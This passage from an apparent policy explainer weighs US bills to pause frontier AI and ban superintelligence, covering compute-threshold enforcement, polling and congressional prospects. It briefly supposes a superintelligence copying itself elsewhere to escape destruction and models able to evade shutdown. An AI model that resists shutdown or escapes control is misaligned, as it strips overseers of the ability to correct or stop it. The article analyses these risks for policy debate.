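A system that outperformed scientists might cure diseases or find cheaper sources of energy, and a ban would prevent those benefits along with the danger. Supporters can answer that weaker or more specialised systems, most of which the permanent ban would allow, could provide many of the same benefits. They can also answer that Congress could repeal the ban if researchers learned to control such a system. Both replies are reasonable defences of the ban but weaker defences of the pause, which would stop work on models that are nowhere near superintelligence. People who would have benefited from a better medical model in 2027 would go without it during the pause, and the bill sets no limit on how long that might last.

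### Finding the people who break the rule

Enforcing a limit on computation is easiest when only a few companies have the hardware to reach it. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would pass 10^25 operations in about 28 hours at full theoretical speed, or three days at a more realistic 40%. Inspectors would know where such clusters are, because they are enormous and use a lot of electricity. But 5,000 of the same chips at 40% would reach the same total in 58 days. Many more organisations could afford that number of chips, and finding all of them would require records of who owns and rents the chips.

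Better training methods would make the problem worse. The Secretary could respond by lowering the threshold, but the law would then cover more companies. Imperfect enforcement still isn't a decisive objection, because the laboratories closest to superintelligence are large and well known and need thousands of staff, so a law that stopped only them would delay it considerably.

The department would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence" if someone built one anyway, but this last resort looks weaker. Officials could destroy a system that stayed on its developer's computers and didn't resist, but one that could disempower humanity might have copied itself elsewhere by then. Its makers would also still know how they had built it.

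### Public opinion and prospects

In September 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". AP's report doesn't include the full question. It also presents the poll as a sign that the public wants the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, which is a broader claim than the figure supports. People worried about jobs or electricity bills might want AI to slow down without wanting a ban. The poll is good evidence that many Americans would be receptive to a politician who proposes slowing AI down, but it doesn't show how many would accept a pause that stopped improvements to the models they use.

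Campaigners are trying to use that unease to pressure Congress. In early December the group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear weapons. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. The same week, Sanders told the Senate that AI should be treated as a national emergency and that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say people can't control.

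Both bills are still in committee, S. 5493 in Senate Commerce and H.R. 10538 in House Oversight and Government Reform. Unless they pass before this Congress ends, Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce them in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor of the House bill, wrote the day after the November elections that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

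Democratic control should make a hearing easier to get, but the bill would still need Republican support, and Democrats are divided on slowing AI down. Lawmakers may agree more easily on parts of the bill, such as the duty to remove a model's ability to evade shutdown, which would not require them to agree on a definition of superintelligence.
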